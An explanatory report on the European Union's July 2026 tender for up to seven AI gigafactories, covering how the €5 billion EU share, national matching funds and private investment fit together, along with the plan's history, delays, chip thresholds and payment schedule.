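# The European Union's €5 billion for AI gigafactories

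## What the European Commission announced on 30 July 2026

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a tender for up to seven "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for artificial intelligence. Private-led groups of companies and investors would build and run them inside the EU. The EU and 18 of its member states offered the winners guaranteed purchases of computing time, which is the right to use a centre's chips and services for a set number of hours. The EU's share of those purchases could reach €5 billion.

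On 30 July the Commission opened a competition to build AI gigafactories, and the organisers expect to choose the winners in early 2027. Each winning consortium has to raise the money to build its machine, and the public buyers will pay for hours on it once it is working. Much of the coverage wrongly described the public money as funding for construction.

### The offer

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) runs the tender and will sign the contracts. In slides for a June 2026 information session, it described itself as an EU body in Luxembourg, with a board made up of the Commission, 38 participating states and three private members. It has put 12 supercomputers into service across Europe. EU governments added gigafactories to its mandate only in January 2026.

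EuroHPC JU's press release that day, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), invited bids from consortia and special purpose vehicles, which are companies that partners set up for a single project. Companies, public bodies and investors can all take part. Winners must start operating within 18 months of signing, which fits the mid-2028 start date in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU later moved the deadline to 3 December for the larger projects and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

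Seven is the maximum number of gigafactories, although the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, announced "at least 7". EuroHPC plans to sign contracts with the highest-ranked bidders only as far as its budget allows.

Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a consortium must finance, build and equip its centre and then pass a technical audit before the public buyers start paying. They pay in instalments over five years, at a price they agreed in advance. EuroHPC JU wants the public side to act as an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose guaranteed orders make banks and investors more willing to provide the rest of the money, which is most of the total. It estimates that developing, equipping and running one gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion. The buyers are ordering a managed service that includes software, ready-to-use AI models and support as well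 as chips, so that a public office or a small firm can use the centre without its own AI engineers.

### Five, ten or thirty billion euros

News reports gave three different figures for the plan. Loupia (2026), in *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*, wrote for the French technology site Clubic that Brussels was releasing €5 billion to catch up with Washington and Beijing. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* gave the same sum. Foo, in Reuters' *EU aims for seven AI gigafactories with €10 billion plan*, wrote that the EU "will fund" seven centres with €10 billion. The Associated Press also reported €10 billion, in a story that ABC News ran as *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The Next Web's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) gave €30 billion in its headline,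 and Shelton (2026) gave the same total in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*, for the German broadcaster DW.

The €5 billion is the most the EU might spend across the seven centres. Member states must at least match what the EU pays, which would bring public funding to €10 billion. The Commission expects private investors to add €20 billion or more, which would bring the total to at least €30 billion.

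EuroHPC JU has up to €1 billion for gigafactories under the EU's current long-term budget, the Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF), which runs from 2021 to 2027. The other €4 billion would have to come from the 2028–2034 budget, which the EU has yet to adopt. A senior official told reporters that the total was a "best estimate" and that "we cannot pre-empt the decisions about the next MFF", according to The Next Web. The verb in Loupia's headline, *débloque* ("releases"), is therefore accurate for only about a fifth of the €5 billion.

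The national half of the public money is similarly uncertain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), a think tank's note from the same day, put the only firm EU commitment at around €1 billion and added that the member states were expected to match it. By that count, about €2 billion of the €10 billion total had backing. Some states had still not finished budgeting for their share in November.

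The €30 billion total combines two different kinds of money. Investors and lenders have to cover the cost of a centre before it opens, while the public €10 billion would arrive afterwards as revenue, spread over years. The total is a reasonable rough measure of the whole venture, since seven centres at €4–5 billion each come to €28–35 billion, but there is no €30 billion fund. Shelton wrote that EuroHPC would collect and distribute the money, which can be true of at most the public €10 billion.

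### The states that signed

Before the launch, 18 of the EU's 27 member states had signed a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC, a contract to buy computing time together. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, which reproduces the Commission's announcement, lists the signatories as the EU's five most populous countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland), Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovakia and Sweden. The nine that had not signed were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg (where EuroHPC has its seat), Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia.

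The 18 did not all sign up for the same thing. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* separates "participating" from "contributing" countries:

| Role | Medium-sized projects | Large projects |
|---|---|---|
| Participating | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
| Contributing | Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Sweden | none |

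The ten participating countries are presumably the would-be hosts, since The Next Web also counted ten countries lining up to host a centre.

A state that has signed owes its share only if a winning project is located on its territory, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, which predates the tender. If none is, the commitment lapses, though the state may still choose to buy computing time at a gigafactory elsewhere. France made one such commitment on the day of the launch, when its government undertook to order €100 million worth of computing capacity from whichever project wins on French soil, for use by its public administrations, research bodies and hospitals.

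### What counts as a gigafactory

The consortia will buy their processors from chipmakers and rent out access to them. The word "gigafactory" suggests a plant that makes something, and Shelton wrongly wrote that the facilities "will produce advanced AI processors".

The processors in question are accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of AI. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia; Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. AI developers and users need them for three sorts of work:

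- **Training** creates a model. A developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, step by step, until its output improves. For the largest models many thousands of accelerators work on a single job for weeks and exchange results all the while, so they need very fast links between them.
- **Fine-tuning** is a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a narrower task, such as reading medical records.
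- **Inference** is the everyday running of a finished model to answer requests.

EuroHPC JU wants gigafactories that can handle all of this for very large models. However, public users will share the machines with commercial customers. If a public user needs one undivided block of chips for an exceptionally heavy training job, the consortium only has to provide it on a "best-efforts basis".

EuroHPC measures a centre's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, because accelerators differ too much in speed for a simple chip count to be useful. The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, counts as 1, Nvidia's B300 as 3.02 and its Rubin chip as 7.27. A centre's capacity is the number of chips multiplied by their score. The tender has two lots. Each of the four medium-sized projects in Lot 1 must eventually have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about 24,800 B300s or 10,300 Rubins.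 Each of the three large projects in Lot 2 must have at least 100,000, or about 13,800 Rubins.

Four of the seven gigafactories have the lower minimum. EuroHPC JU uses the H100 only as a unit of measurement, and it expects bidders to install the newest chips on the market, of which they will need far fewer. ABC News and The Next Web were therefore wrong to report that every gigafactory would hold at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips.

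The thresholds come from a comparison with Europe's AI Factories, 19 smaller, publicly funded AI computing centres around European supercomputers, whose services include free support for start-ups and small firms. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has an estimated 24,000 H100-equivalents, and a gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many. Seven full-scale gigafactories would have at least 600,000 in total. The Associated Press reported that they would "more than double" the computing power of the existing network. This seems correct, and is probably an understatement, because the 19 AI Factories would have 456,000 between them even if they were all as big as JUPITER. The comparison leaves out privately owned data centres, such as the one the French AI company Mistral runs in Paris.

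The winners do not have to reach full scale at once. The current EU budget funds Phase 1, in which a medium-sized project needs only 25,000 H100-equivalents and a large one 40,000. Phase 2, the expansion to full size, depends on the next budget. The €1 billion that the EU already has would therefore help to start seven centres. At the Phase 1 minimum, each would be between one and 1.7 times the size of JUPITER, and none would yet meet EuroHPC's threshold for a gigafactory.

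### The Commission's reasons

According to the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* web page, Europe faces "a critical deficit in large-scale computing infrastructure", which it needs to train, adapt and run the next wave of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The Commission regards this shortage as a threat to Europe's competitiveness and its "strategic autonomy", meaning its ability to act without depending on other powers.

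Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, said that access to computing power on this scale is "a strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates", a line most outlets reprinted. In the fuller statement in Eunews (2026), she also welcomed the joint work of member states, industry and the Commission on facilities that are "key to our technological sovereignty".

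The other half of the argument is that Europe's dependence on foreign technology threatens its sovereignty. When the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform presented the tender, it said the EU relies on non-EU countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The five largest cloud providers in the EU are all American. In a June 2026 report to the European Parliament, quoted by ABC News, the Commission warned that dependence on such companies "will continue to expose data to third-country access" and that a critical service might be interrupted. European leaders have gone further and spoken of foreign technology being "weaponized" against Europeans.

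The 80% figure is weak support for this case because it covers everything from software to patents, and so does not measure how much computing power Europe lacks or who owns it. The shortage and the dependence also call for different remedies. An American cloud company could ease the shortage by building more data centres in Europe, but that would increase the dependence. A centre under European control would help with both, provided that European firms want to use it. The Commission therefore insists on infrastructure that operates under EU law and on AI that follows EU standards for data protection, safety, security and ethics.

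The chips will not be under European control, at least at first. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so that the winning consortia can get the hardware they need. The Next Web called this a central awkwardness in the plan, because the EU would be trying to become independent of these companies by buying from them. The Commission hopes that large, predictable orders from the gigafactories will encourage European companies to design AI processors and, "in due course", to manufacture them.

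## From the Paris pledge to the tender, February 2025 to July 2026

With the tender of July 2026, the EU carried out a promise it had made almost eighteen months earlier. By then, the planned number of centres had risen from four to five to seven, and the EU's support had changed from a stake in an investment fund to a promise to buy computing time.

### The pledge in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told an AI summit in Paris that the EU would "mobilise" €200 billion for AI through an initiative called InvestAI. The Commission uses "mobilise" to cover money it gets others to spend as well as the EU's own. Fortune (2025) reported that the EU would contribute €50 billion and that "providers, investors and industry" had pledged the rest.

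Gigafactories were the most concrete part of the initiative. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a new €20 billion fund to finance four of them, each with around 100,000 chips, about four times as many as the AI Factories then under construction. They would specialise in training the largest models. Von der Leyen called the scheme "akin to a CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly fund. The Commission afterwards raised the number of centres from four to "up to five", which later accounts usually give as the figure in the Paris plan.

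The fund was to be layered, meaning that investors would hold different classes of share and those holding the riskiest class would lose their money first if a project failed. The Commission wanted to use the EU budget to "derisk" the other partners' investment, presumably by taking the riskiest shares.

The Commission identified no new EU money for any of this. It wrote that its initial funding would come from Horizon Europe (research), Digital Europe (digital infrastructure and skills) and InvestEU (an EU budget guarantee that lets public banks lend more), all of which already existed. It had little choice, because the EU fixes its budget for seven years at a time and the Commission cannot add to it alone. Warso (2026) concluded in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* that the Commission had assembled the €50 billion from programmes that became law long before Paris. National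 contributions probably made up some of it, though neither the speech nor the press release made this clear.

The other €150 billion came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of investors and large companies led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. The investors, including Blackstone, KKR and EQT, pledged it over five years on the condition that Europe simplify its AI rules. Warso asks whether they would have spent the money in Europe anyway. Venture capitalists were already investing more in European AI firms, putting in about $17.5 billion in 2025, up from a little over $10 billion the year before. But the pledge averages €30 billion a year, roughly twice the 2025 venture figure. Some of it could therefore be additional, although the pledge also covers other kinds of investment, and nobody has published a baseline to measure it against.

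Even the full €200 billion is less than the EU's investment in AI in 2023 alone, according to a broad OECD estimate cited by Warso. The estimate puts that year's investment by public bodies and companies at about €257 billion.

### The action plan and the 77 proposals

The Commission made gigafactories a core part of its AI Continent Action Plan, launched on 9 April 2025. The Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push* cited a new Stanford University count of 40 "notable" AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe, all French. The EU was then planning 13 AI Factories, a number that later grew to 19.

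The Commission then asked who might want to build a gigafactory. By the usual count, it received 76 expressions of interest in mid-2025, though its web page now gives the number as 77 proposals, for 60 sites in 16 member states. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen put the proposed investment at more than €230 billion over three to five years. This was more than the whole of InvestAI and over eleven times the €20 billion fund.

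The call was informal and the proposals were not binding, so companies could reply without risking money and gain a chance to influence the rules. The amounts were also "indicative", and they look low for gigafactories. The 77 proposals totalled €230 billion, or about €3 billion each, while EuroHPC JU now estimates that one gigafactory costs €4–5 billion or more. The proposals did show that companies in more than half of the member states wanted a site, which made it harder for the Commission to stop at four or five.

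Von der Leyen hinted that the EU might favour countries already hosting AI Factories, as Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* noted. This would help Finland, where a group led by Nokia wanted to expand the LUMI supercomputer into a gigafactory.

On 4 December 2025 the Commission signed a memorandum of understanding on gigafactories with the European Investment Bank (EIB) and its subsidiary, the European Investment Fund. The EIB is the EU's long-term lender, owned by the member states and funded mostly by selling bonds. A gigafactory consortium has to find billions of euros before it has any customers, so a large public lender could matter as much to it as a grant. The three institutions named one another as partners in financing the gigafactories, but the memorandum provided no loans and set no sums.

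### What the January 2026 regulation changed

EuroHPC JU had no legal power to support gigafactories when the Commission promised them. EU law allowed it to buy supercomputers and set up AI Factories. The most advanced of these could develop "mainly middle-range AI models", according to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) from the Council of the European Union, where national ministers adopt EU laws.

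The Commission proposed the change to the EuroHPC regulation on 15 July 2025, and ministers were due to settle their common position at a meeting on 8–9 December (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC*, 2025). The Council opened a written vote on 15 January 2026 and closed it the next day with every delegation in favour (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, 2026). On 20 January the regulation took effect and EuroHPC JU (2026) announced its wider mandate, which also covers quantum technology.

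The regulation allows EuroHPC JU to select gigafactory consortia together with the member states, sign long contracts with them and pass the EU's computing time on to users. Public bodies, small firms working on private innovation and companies in certain EU-funded research projects must get that time free. EuroHPC JU may also negotiate framework contracts that the consortia can use for scarce parts such as AI processors. An existing AI Factory can grow into a gigafactory, as the Finnish group hoped, but the EU's earlier payments must count towards its share of the larger machine.

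In Paris, von der Leyen had described gigafactories as centres for training very large models. The regulation widened the definition to facilities that can handle a model's whole life, "from development to large-scale inference". This makes it easier for a consortium to earn its money back, because inference brings in paying customers every day, while only a handful of European companies train very large models. The Council set no minimum number of chips in the definition, and put the comparison with the most powerful AI Factories only in the preamble.

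For the money, the Council gave EuroHPC JU a choice:

- **Paying towards the equipment.** The EU covers up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure. EuroHPC JU owns that part of the machine for at least five years. If it then hands its part over to the consortium, it receives the remaining value as computing time.
- **Committing to buy computing time.** The EU agrees in advance to buy hours worth up to the same amount, for a period of at least five years. It owns none of the equipment.

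Under both options, one or more participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. The public side gets computing time in proportion to what it pays. The consortium covers the rest of the investment and all the running costs.

The two options distribute risk differently. If the EU helped to buy the equipment, the consortium could borrow less, but the public would own part of a machine that loses value quickly as better chips appear. With a purchase commitment, the consortium has to finance the whole machine, and the public pays only for a centre that works. EuroHPC JU chose the purchase commitment in the tender. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this as "public money as guaranteed demand" and quotes the tender's phrase for the result, a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". By contrast, governments own and pay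 for CERN.

### Seven months late

The Commission repeatedly missed its dates for the formal call. Digital Watch had reported that the call would come by the end of 2025, with construction starting as early as 2026. In December Virkkunen moved it to January or February 2026. The Commission's web page later gave summer 2026, and in June EuroHPC JU was aiming for early July. The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*, published in June, quoted Maria Nowicka, a policy researcher at the think tank Interface, as saying of the delays, "I think I've lost count." The tender opened on 30 July, about seven months after the first reported date.

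The law caused some of the delay, because EuroHPC JU could not open the competition until the participating states had signed the joint procurement agreement and promised their shares. Finding private money was also difficult. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reported that private parties had to supply 65% of the financing and that this was already holding up some member states.

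The delay also made one source of national money harder to use. The Council had put the regulation into force the day after its publication so that governments could use what remained of their grants and loans from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. They had to transfer that money irrevocably to EuroHPC JU by 31 August 2026. A call in early 2026 might have given them some idea of which projects were strong. Instead, the tender opened one month before the transfer deadline, and EuroHPC JU would not choose the winners until 2027. A government could still pay in and, if its project lost, redirect the money to that project or to another AI or quantum investment without EU support.

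*EU's AI Data Center Plans Stumble Due to Delays, Funding Issues*, by Kyriasoglou, Volpicelli and Hernanz Lizarraga for Bloomberg, reported that the delays and funding problems were also alienating some partners. According to The Next Web, the field had narrowed from about 70 interested companies to about ten groups, with at most one per country. These figures exaggerate the loss of interest, because one group can contain many companies and a limit of one bid per country would have forced rivals to team up or drop out even if all of them were still keen. More worryingly, at least two consortia were reconsidering whether to bid at all if the Commission made the project much smaller.

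The Next Web also wrote that the EU would provide €4.1 billion in subsidies for five centres. This is probably a misreading of the regulation, whose €4.12 billion ceiling covers everything the EU pays to EuroHPC JU under the current budget, including supercomputers, AI Factories and quantum research. Far less was available for gigafactories. According to Creative Collaboration's *EU AI gigafactory plan stumbles as delays alienate partners* (2026), a repost of The Next Web's reporting from 2 June, the EU could fund only two of the five centres before 2028.

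### The redesign of June 2026

Two weeks later, on 16 June, EuroHPC JU presented a different plan to companies at an online information session. Its slides, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), described four medium-sized centres and three large ones, seven in total instead of five. Each consortium would build in two phases, with up to 18 months to set up a first, smaller deployment and up to 12 months to expand it to full scale. Every slide on the terms was marked as not legally binding, but the tender kept the main features.

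The South Korean site Digital Today, relying on an 18 June article in the cryptocurrency outlet Cryptopolitan, reported that the Commission had scaled back its original plan for the data centre tender. Six weeks later, eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) presented the same design as an expansion of the earlier plan, after "strong interest from EU countries and industry".

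The right description depends on the phase. The table adds up the sizes that the Commission and EuroHPC JU gave at each stage. The earlier figures are rough planned chip counts, while those from June 2026 are minimums in H100-equivalents.

| Version of the plan | Centres | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 | about 100,000 | about 400,000 |
| Late 2025 | 5 | about 100,000 | about 500,000 |
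| June 2026, Phase 1 | 7 | 25,000 or 40,000 | 220,000 |
| June 2026, full scale | 7 | 75,000 or 100,000 | 600,000 |

At full scale, the seven centres would have a fifth more capacity than the five in the previous plan, even though four of them have a lower minimum. Phase 1 alone would have less than half the previous plan's capacity, so the plan is an expansion only if it includes later capacity for which the EU does not yet have the money. The 25,000 figure for Phase 1 is also not directly comparable with the original 100,000, because it describes the first stage of a medium-sized centre and the original figure describes a finished large one.

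The EU probably split the projects into phases because of its budget. EuroHPC JU's slides mark the money for Phase 1 as "secured", while Phase 2 starts only "upon availability of funds". The EU has €1 billion for gigafactories until the end of 2027 and plans to contribute €500 million to a medium-sized centre over both phases. The €1 billion would cover its full share of only two such centres, the same number that The Next Web had reported as fundable. With phases, it could make a smaller first payment to all seven.

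By this measure, the redesign made little difference to how much computing capacity the current budget would support. Two centres of the original size would have had about 200,000 chips, and the seven first phases have a combined minimum of 220,000 H100-equivalents. But seven countries could host a project instead of two, which must have made the plan more attractive to 18 governments, though EuroHPC JU did not give this as a reason.

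Dividing the capacity has a technical drawback, because training depends on very fast links between chips and a developer cannot simply combine seven centres in seven countries. The smallest permitted Phase 1 centre would roughly match JUPITER, in the class of machine that the Council considered suitable for "mainly middle-range" models. The consortia that threatened to withdraw if the project shrank also had a reasonable commercial worry. A company that wants to rent out a very large training cluster has less to offer if it can count on public orders for only a third of one.

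A better argument that the plan was scaled back concerns the unit used to count chips. In Paris the Commission had promised around 100,000 "last-generation" chips per centre, by which it meant the latest generation. The tender instead counts capacity in equivalents of the H100, a chip from 2022. At 7.27 H100-equivalents per Rubin, a single centre with 100,000 Rubins would have more capacity than all seven gigafactories at their full-scale minimum. If the Commission meant the newest chips at the time of building, the plan shrank enormously.

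It probably did not mean them that way. In the same statement it described the centres as about four times the size of the AI Factories, and four times JUPITER is about 96,000 H100-equivalents. EuroHPC JU kept using that measure. But a fixed target becomes easier to reach every year as chips improve, and by 2028 a centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents will be much less impressive than it would have been in early 2025.

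### Open Future's attempt to trace the money

On 23 June, a week after the information session, Open Future published *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study of whether anyone can check the EU's claims about AI investment. It covers the EU's budget programmes, the EIB's funds and the main commercial databases on private investment, but not national budgets. It examines what each source covers, how detailed it is and whether a researcher can download the data in usable form.

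They concluded that the headline figures are "effectively unverifiable". One reason is that officials add together legal spending limits, guarantees, targets for private investment, private pledges and actual payments. The Commission also announces some sums more than once. In 2018 it set a goal of investing at least €1 billion a year in AI from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, and years later it presented €1 billion from the same programmes as a new milestone.

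More fundamentally, the EU has no common definition of AI spending. Horizon Europe projects carry subject labels that include AI. The EIB's project database has no such category, so a researcher has to search the descriptions for keywords, and the EU's regional funds have no code for AI either. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, recommended one labelling system for all programmes. The Commission refused because of the cost and administrative burden, and the Council sided with it that November. The concern about the burden is reasonable, since thousands of projects use some AI and somebody would have to decide which ones count. But without a common label, neither the Commission nor anyone else can show whether it has met a €50 billion target.

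Private money is even harder to follow. When Warso and Keseru wrote, neither the Commission nor the companies in the AI Champions Initiative had explained how they would distribute the €150 billion. The companies' pledge letter had also asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. When the EIB Group invests through other funds, it names the companies that ultimately receive the money but not the amounts.

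Warso and Keseru found that most of the figures quoted for gigafactories were targets. Sixteen months after Paris, the €20 billion InvestAI fund was still a political announcement without a final legal or financial structure. According to the Warso and Keseru summary, the Commission announced a further €100 billion in June 2026 as part of a package on technological sovereignty.

The €200 billion announced in Paris equals the total of the EU's 2018 goal, which was €20 billion a year for a decade. If the Paris money arrives over five years, as the private investors promised for their part, the annual amount doubles. Warso and Keseru call the increase tenfold, but that compares the whole Paris sum with one year of the earlier goal.

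Purchases of computing time should be easier to follow than the rest of InvestAI, because they all go through EuroHPC JU. It publishes its tenders in the EU's procurement journal, and its annual accounts show what it has committed and what it has paid. The accounts come out as PDF files several months after the year they cover. If EuroHPC JU signs the first contracts in 2027 and the centres open in mid-2028, outsiders will be able to check the commitments in 2028 and the first payments in 2029.

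## Where the €5 billion comes from and when it is paid

The €5 billion covers seven projects, with a smaller amount for Phase 1 and a larger amount for Phase 2 of each. EuroHPC JU's tender specifications set the amounts for each lot, and member states must contribute at least the same amounts.

| | Lot 1: four medium-scale projects | Lot 2: three large-scale projects | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
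| EU, Phase 1 | €100 million each, €400 million in all | €200 million each, €600 million in all | €1 billion |
| EU, Phase 2 (estimate) | up to €400 million each, €1.6 billion in all | up to €800 million each, €2.4 billion in all | €4 billion |
| EU, both phases | up to €500 million each, €2 billion in all | up to €1 billion each, €3 billion in all | €5 billion |
| Member states, minimum match | €500 million each, €2 billion in all | €1 billion each, €3 billion in all | €5 billion |
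| Public total | €1 billion each, €4 billion in all | €2 billion each, €6 billion in all | €10 billion |

The contracts will commit the EU only to the €1 billion in the first row. Before the other €4 billion can be awarded, the EU has to adopt its 2028–2034 budget and the spending programmes under it, set up a successor to EuroHPC JU, approve a financing decision and a work programme, and find the money in its annual budgets. The consortium must also have met its Phase 1 obligations. Even if the budget negotiations go well, a consortium may have to agree its expansion with a different public body, and for less money than the table shows.

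The Phase 1 money comes from the 2021–2027 budget, but the EU can commit money in one budget period and pay it out in the next. EuroHPC JU can commit the €1 billion now, but it will pay nothing until a centre opens, which will almost certainly be after 2027.

### The national half

The matching rule applies to each project separately. A large project needs at least €200 million from governments in Phase 1, which several governments can split. In the specifications' example, one state pays €120 million and another €80 million. France's order of €100 million, reported by Agence Europe, equals the national share of Phase 1 for one medium-scale project. Phase 2 could require up to €400 million more. The French government said it would seek partnerships with other European countries to raise more investment.

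Governments contribute money but do not choose which projects receive it. EU law restricts the aid a state can give to individual companies, and a government that picked its own gigafactory consortium would probably fall under those rules. According to its FAQ from before the tender, EuroHPC JU therefore keeps member states out of the evaluation so that the choice is not legally theirs. A state may not limit its offer to projects located wholly in one country, because that would give it some control over who gets the money.

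If the governments backing a project offer more than the EU does, they can agree to reduce their contributions to the EU's level. They can instead use the extra money to buy more computing time, but State aid rules then apply to the excess.

The EU divides its money for a project with sites in several countries according to the size of the sites. If a large project opened with 40,000 accelerators in one country and 10,000 comparable ones in another, the first site would get €160 million of the EU's €200 million and the second €40 million. Two sites that both reached full gigafactory size would get equal shares. Each host government has to support only the site in its own country.

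The national amounts were still provisional when the tender opened. According to EuroHPC JU's June slides, they become binding six weeks before bids are due.

### From signature to the last payment

The public share of a gigafactory has hardly changed since 2025, but the consortium now has to earn it by selling computing time instead of receiving it as a grant. In draft slides from that year, EuroHPC JU proposed grants of up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment, with industry and investors covering at least 65% and all the running costs. Under the tender, the EU can contribute 17% and the member states are expected to match it, for a total of 34%.

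EuroHPC JU had at one point intended to let each bidder choose between the two forms of support. The tender offers only the purchase, which works as follows:

1. **Signature.** EuroHPC JU signs two contracts with the consortium on the same day. The framework contract contains the general terms for the whole project. The first "specific contract" covers the computing time for Phase 1 and the budget for it.
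2. **Set-up.** The consortium has up to 18 months to install the Phase 1 equipment. It receives no public money during this time.
3. **Opening.** The centre must pass a technical audit. Public payments then start and continue for five years. According to the June slides, the consortium can send a bill at the end of each quarter for the services it has delivered.
4. **Expansion.** When money from the next budget becomes available, EuroHPC JU or its successor signs further specific contracts. The consortium then has up to 12 months to reach full scale and must pass another audit.

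If a consortium signs in mid-2027 and uses the full 18-month set-up period, its centre will open at the end of 2028 and the Phase 1 payments will end in late 2033. The framework contract lasts six and a half years, which is just long enough for set-up and five years of service. Phase 2 needs more time, so the slides allow later contracts to run for up to two years after the framework expires, in this case until late 2035. A Phase 2 purchase lasting a full five years would have to begin by the end of 2030.

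The Next Web objected in June that this schedule, with public money earmarked for 2028 and 2030, would deliver the subsidies years after Europe needed the infrastructure. The objection is weak for Phase 1, because the buyers pay only once a centre is working, and a consortium that opens in 12 months instead of 18 gets its money six months earlier. It is stronger for Phase 2, because a consortium that needs the second public order to finance its expansion has to wait for the EU to agree a budget, however quickly it could build. A richer consortium could expand without that order. The tender sets no upper limit on the size of a centre in either phase, but the EU pays no more for a bigger one.

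### The 17% limit

The amounts in the table are maximums. In each phase, the EU pays the fixed amount for the lot or 17% of the project's equipment cost, whichever is lower.

EuroHPC JU defines equipment cost (IT CAPEX in the tender) as the price of buying and installing the computing systems, without value added tax. This includes:

- accelerators and other processors, memory and storage
- the network between them and the one-off cost of a fibre connection to the internet
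- racks, and the cooling and electrical parts that serve them directly
- the software needed to run the machine and offer AI services on it.

The definition excludes the building, site preparation, general utilities and all running costs, so a consortium cannot claim a larger public order by spending more on land, halls or electricity.

Dividing each maximum by 0.17 gives the equipment cost at which a project qualifies for the full EU amount:

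| | Maximum from the EU | Equipment cost needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-scale project, Phase 1 | €100 million | €588 million |
| Medium-scale project, both phases | €500 million | €2.94 billion |
| Large-scale project, Phase 1 | €200 million | €1.18 billion |
| Large-scale project, both phases | €1 billion | €5.88 billion |
| All seven projects, both phases | €5 billion | €29.4 billion |

The EU pays less if a project spends below these levels. A large project that spent €800 million on equipment in Phase 1 would get €136 million from the EU instead of €200 million, and the member states would have to match only the lower sum.

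The last figure in the table, €29.4 billion, is close to the €30 billion headline total. Subtracting the €10 billion of public money leaves €19.4 billion, nearly the €20 billion that the Commission expects from private investors. The Commission may have worked backwards from the limit, since public buyers can cover at most about a third of the equipment cost and private money has to cover the rest. In that case the €20 billion is the amount the plan requires, and is weak evidence of how much investors are willing to provide. Investors would also have to raise more than €20 billion, because they must pay for the equipment of each phase before the public payments for that phase begin. The equipment costs about €5.9 billion in Phase 1 and €23.5 billion in Phase 2, and investors must pay for the buildings as well.

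### One large project in figures

If a Lot 2 project qualifies for the full amount, the EU buys €200 million of computing time in Phase 1 and the member states buy another €200 million. Spread over five years, the combined €400 million comes to €80 million a year, or €20 million a quarter. To draw the full EU share, the consortium must have spent about €1.18 billion on equipment.

How much computing time the public gets for its €80 million a year depends on the price in the winning bid. At the Phase 1 minimum of 40,000 H100-equivalents, a centre running continuously would supply about 350 million H100-equivalent hours a year. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour, the public buyers would get 40 million of those hours, or 11% of the capacity. To get 34%, in line with their share of the equipment cost, they would need a price of about €0.67 an hour, covering software and support as well as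 the chips. EuroHPC JU expects prices to reflect "exceptional volume discounts" and will compare the bids on price, but the public could easily pay the equivalent of a third of the equipment cost and receive much less than a third of the computing time.

Over both phases, the same project could sell public buyers up to €2 billion of computing time. To receive the EU's half in full, it would need €5.88 billion of equipment, which is more than EuroHPC JU's minimum estimate of €4–5 billion for a whole gigafactory, including running costs. If all the money went on equipment, the EU could pay at most €850 million to a €5 billion project and €680 million to a €4 billion one. The real maximum would be lower because some of the money has to go on the building and running costs. However, EuroHPC JU's estimate is a minimum and applies to both lots, so a large project may well cost more than €5 billion.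 A medium-scale project needs only €2.94 billion of equipment, which fits more comfortably within the estimate.

The minimum sizes also make it look unlikely that the full €5 billion will be paid. If a large project builds only the 40,000 H100-equivalents that Phase 1 requires, it draws the full EU share for that phase if equipment costs about €29,400 per unit. Phase 2 adds at least 60,000 more. To draw the full €800 million for that minimum, the consortium would have to spend €4.7 billion, or about €78,400 per unit. It would be very odd for a consortium to pay more than twice as much per unit for later equipment, since computing capacity normally gets cheaper with each generation of chips.

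If every project instead builds only the minimum, and the cost per unit stays at the level that just earns the full Phase 1 amount, the EU would pay €300 million to each large project and €200 million to each medium-scale one in Phase 2. Over both phases, it would pay €2.7 billion for all seven projects. The total could be higher if Phase 1 equipment costs more per unit, and lower if prices fall. To reach €5 billion, the consortia would probably have to build far more than the minimum. Some may, since the tender rewards larger bids. Spending the full €5 billion therefore depends on how much the consortia choose to build as well as on the next EU budget.

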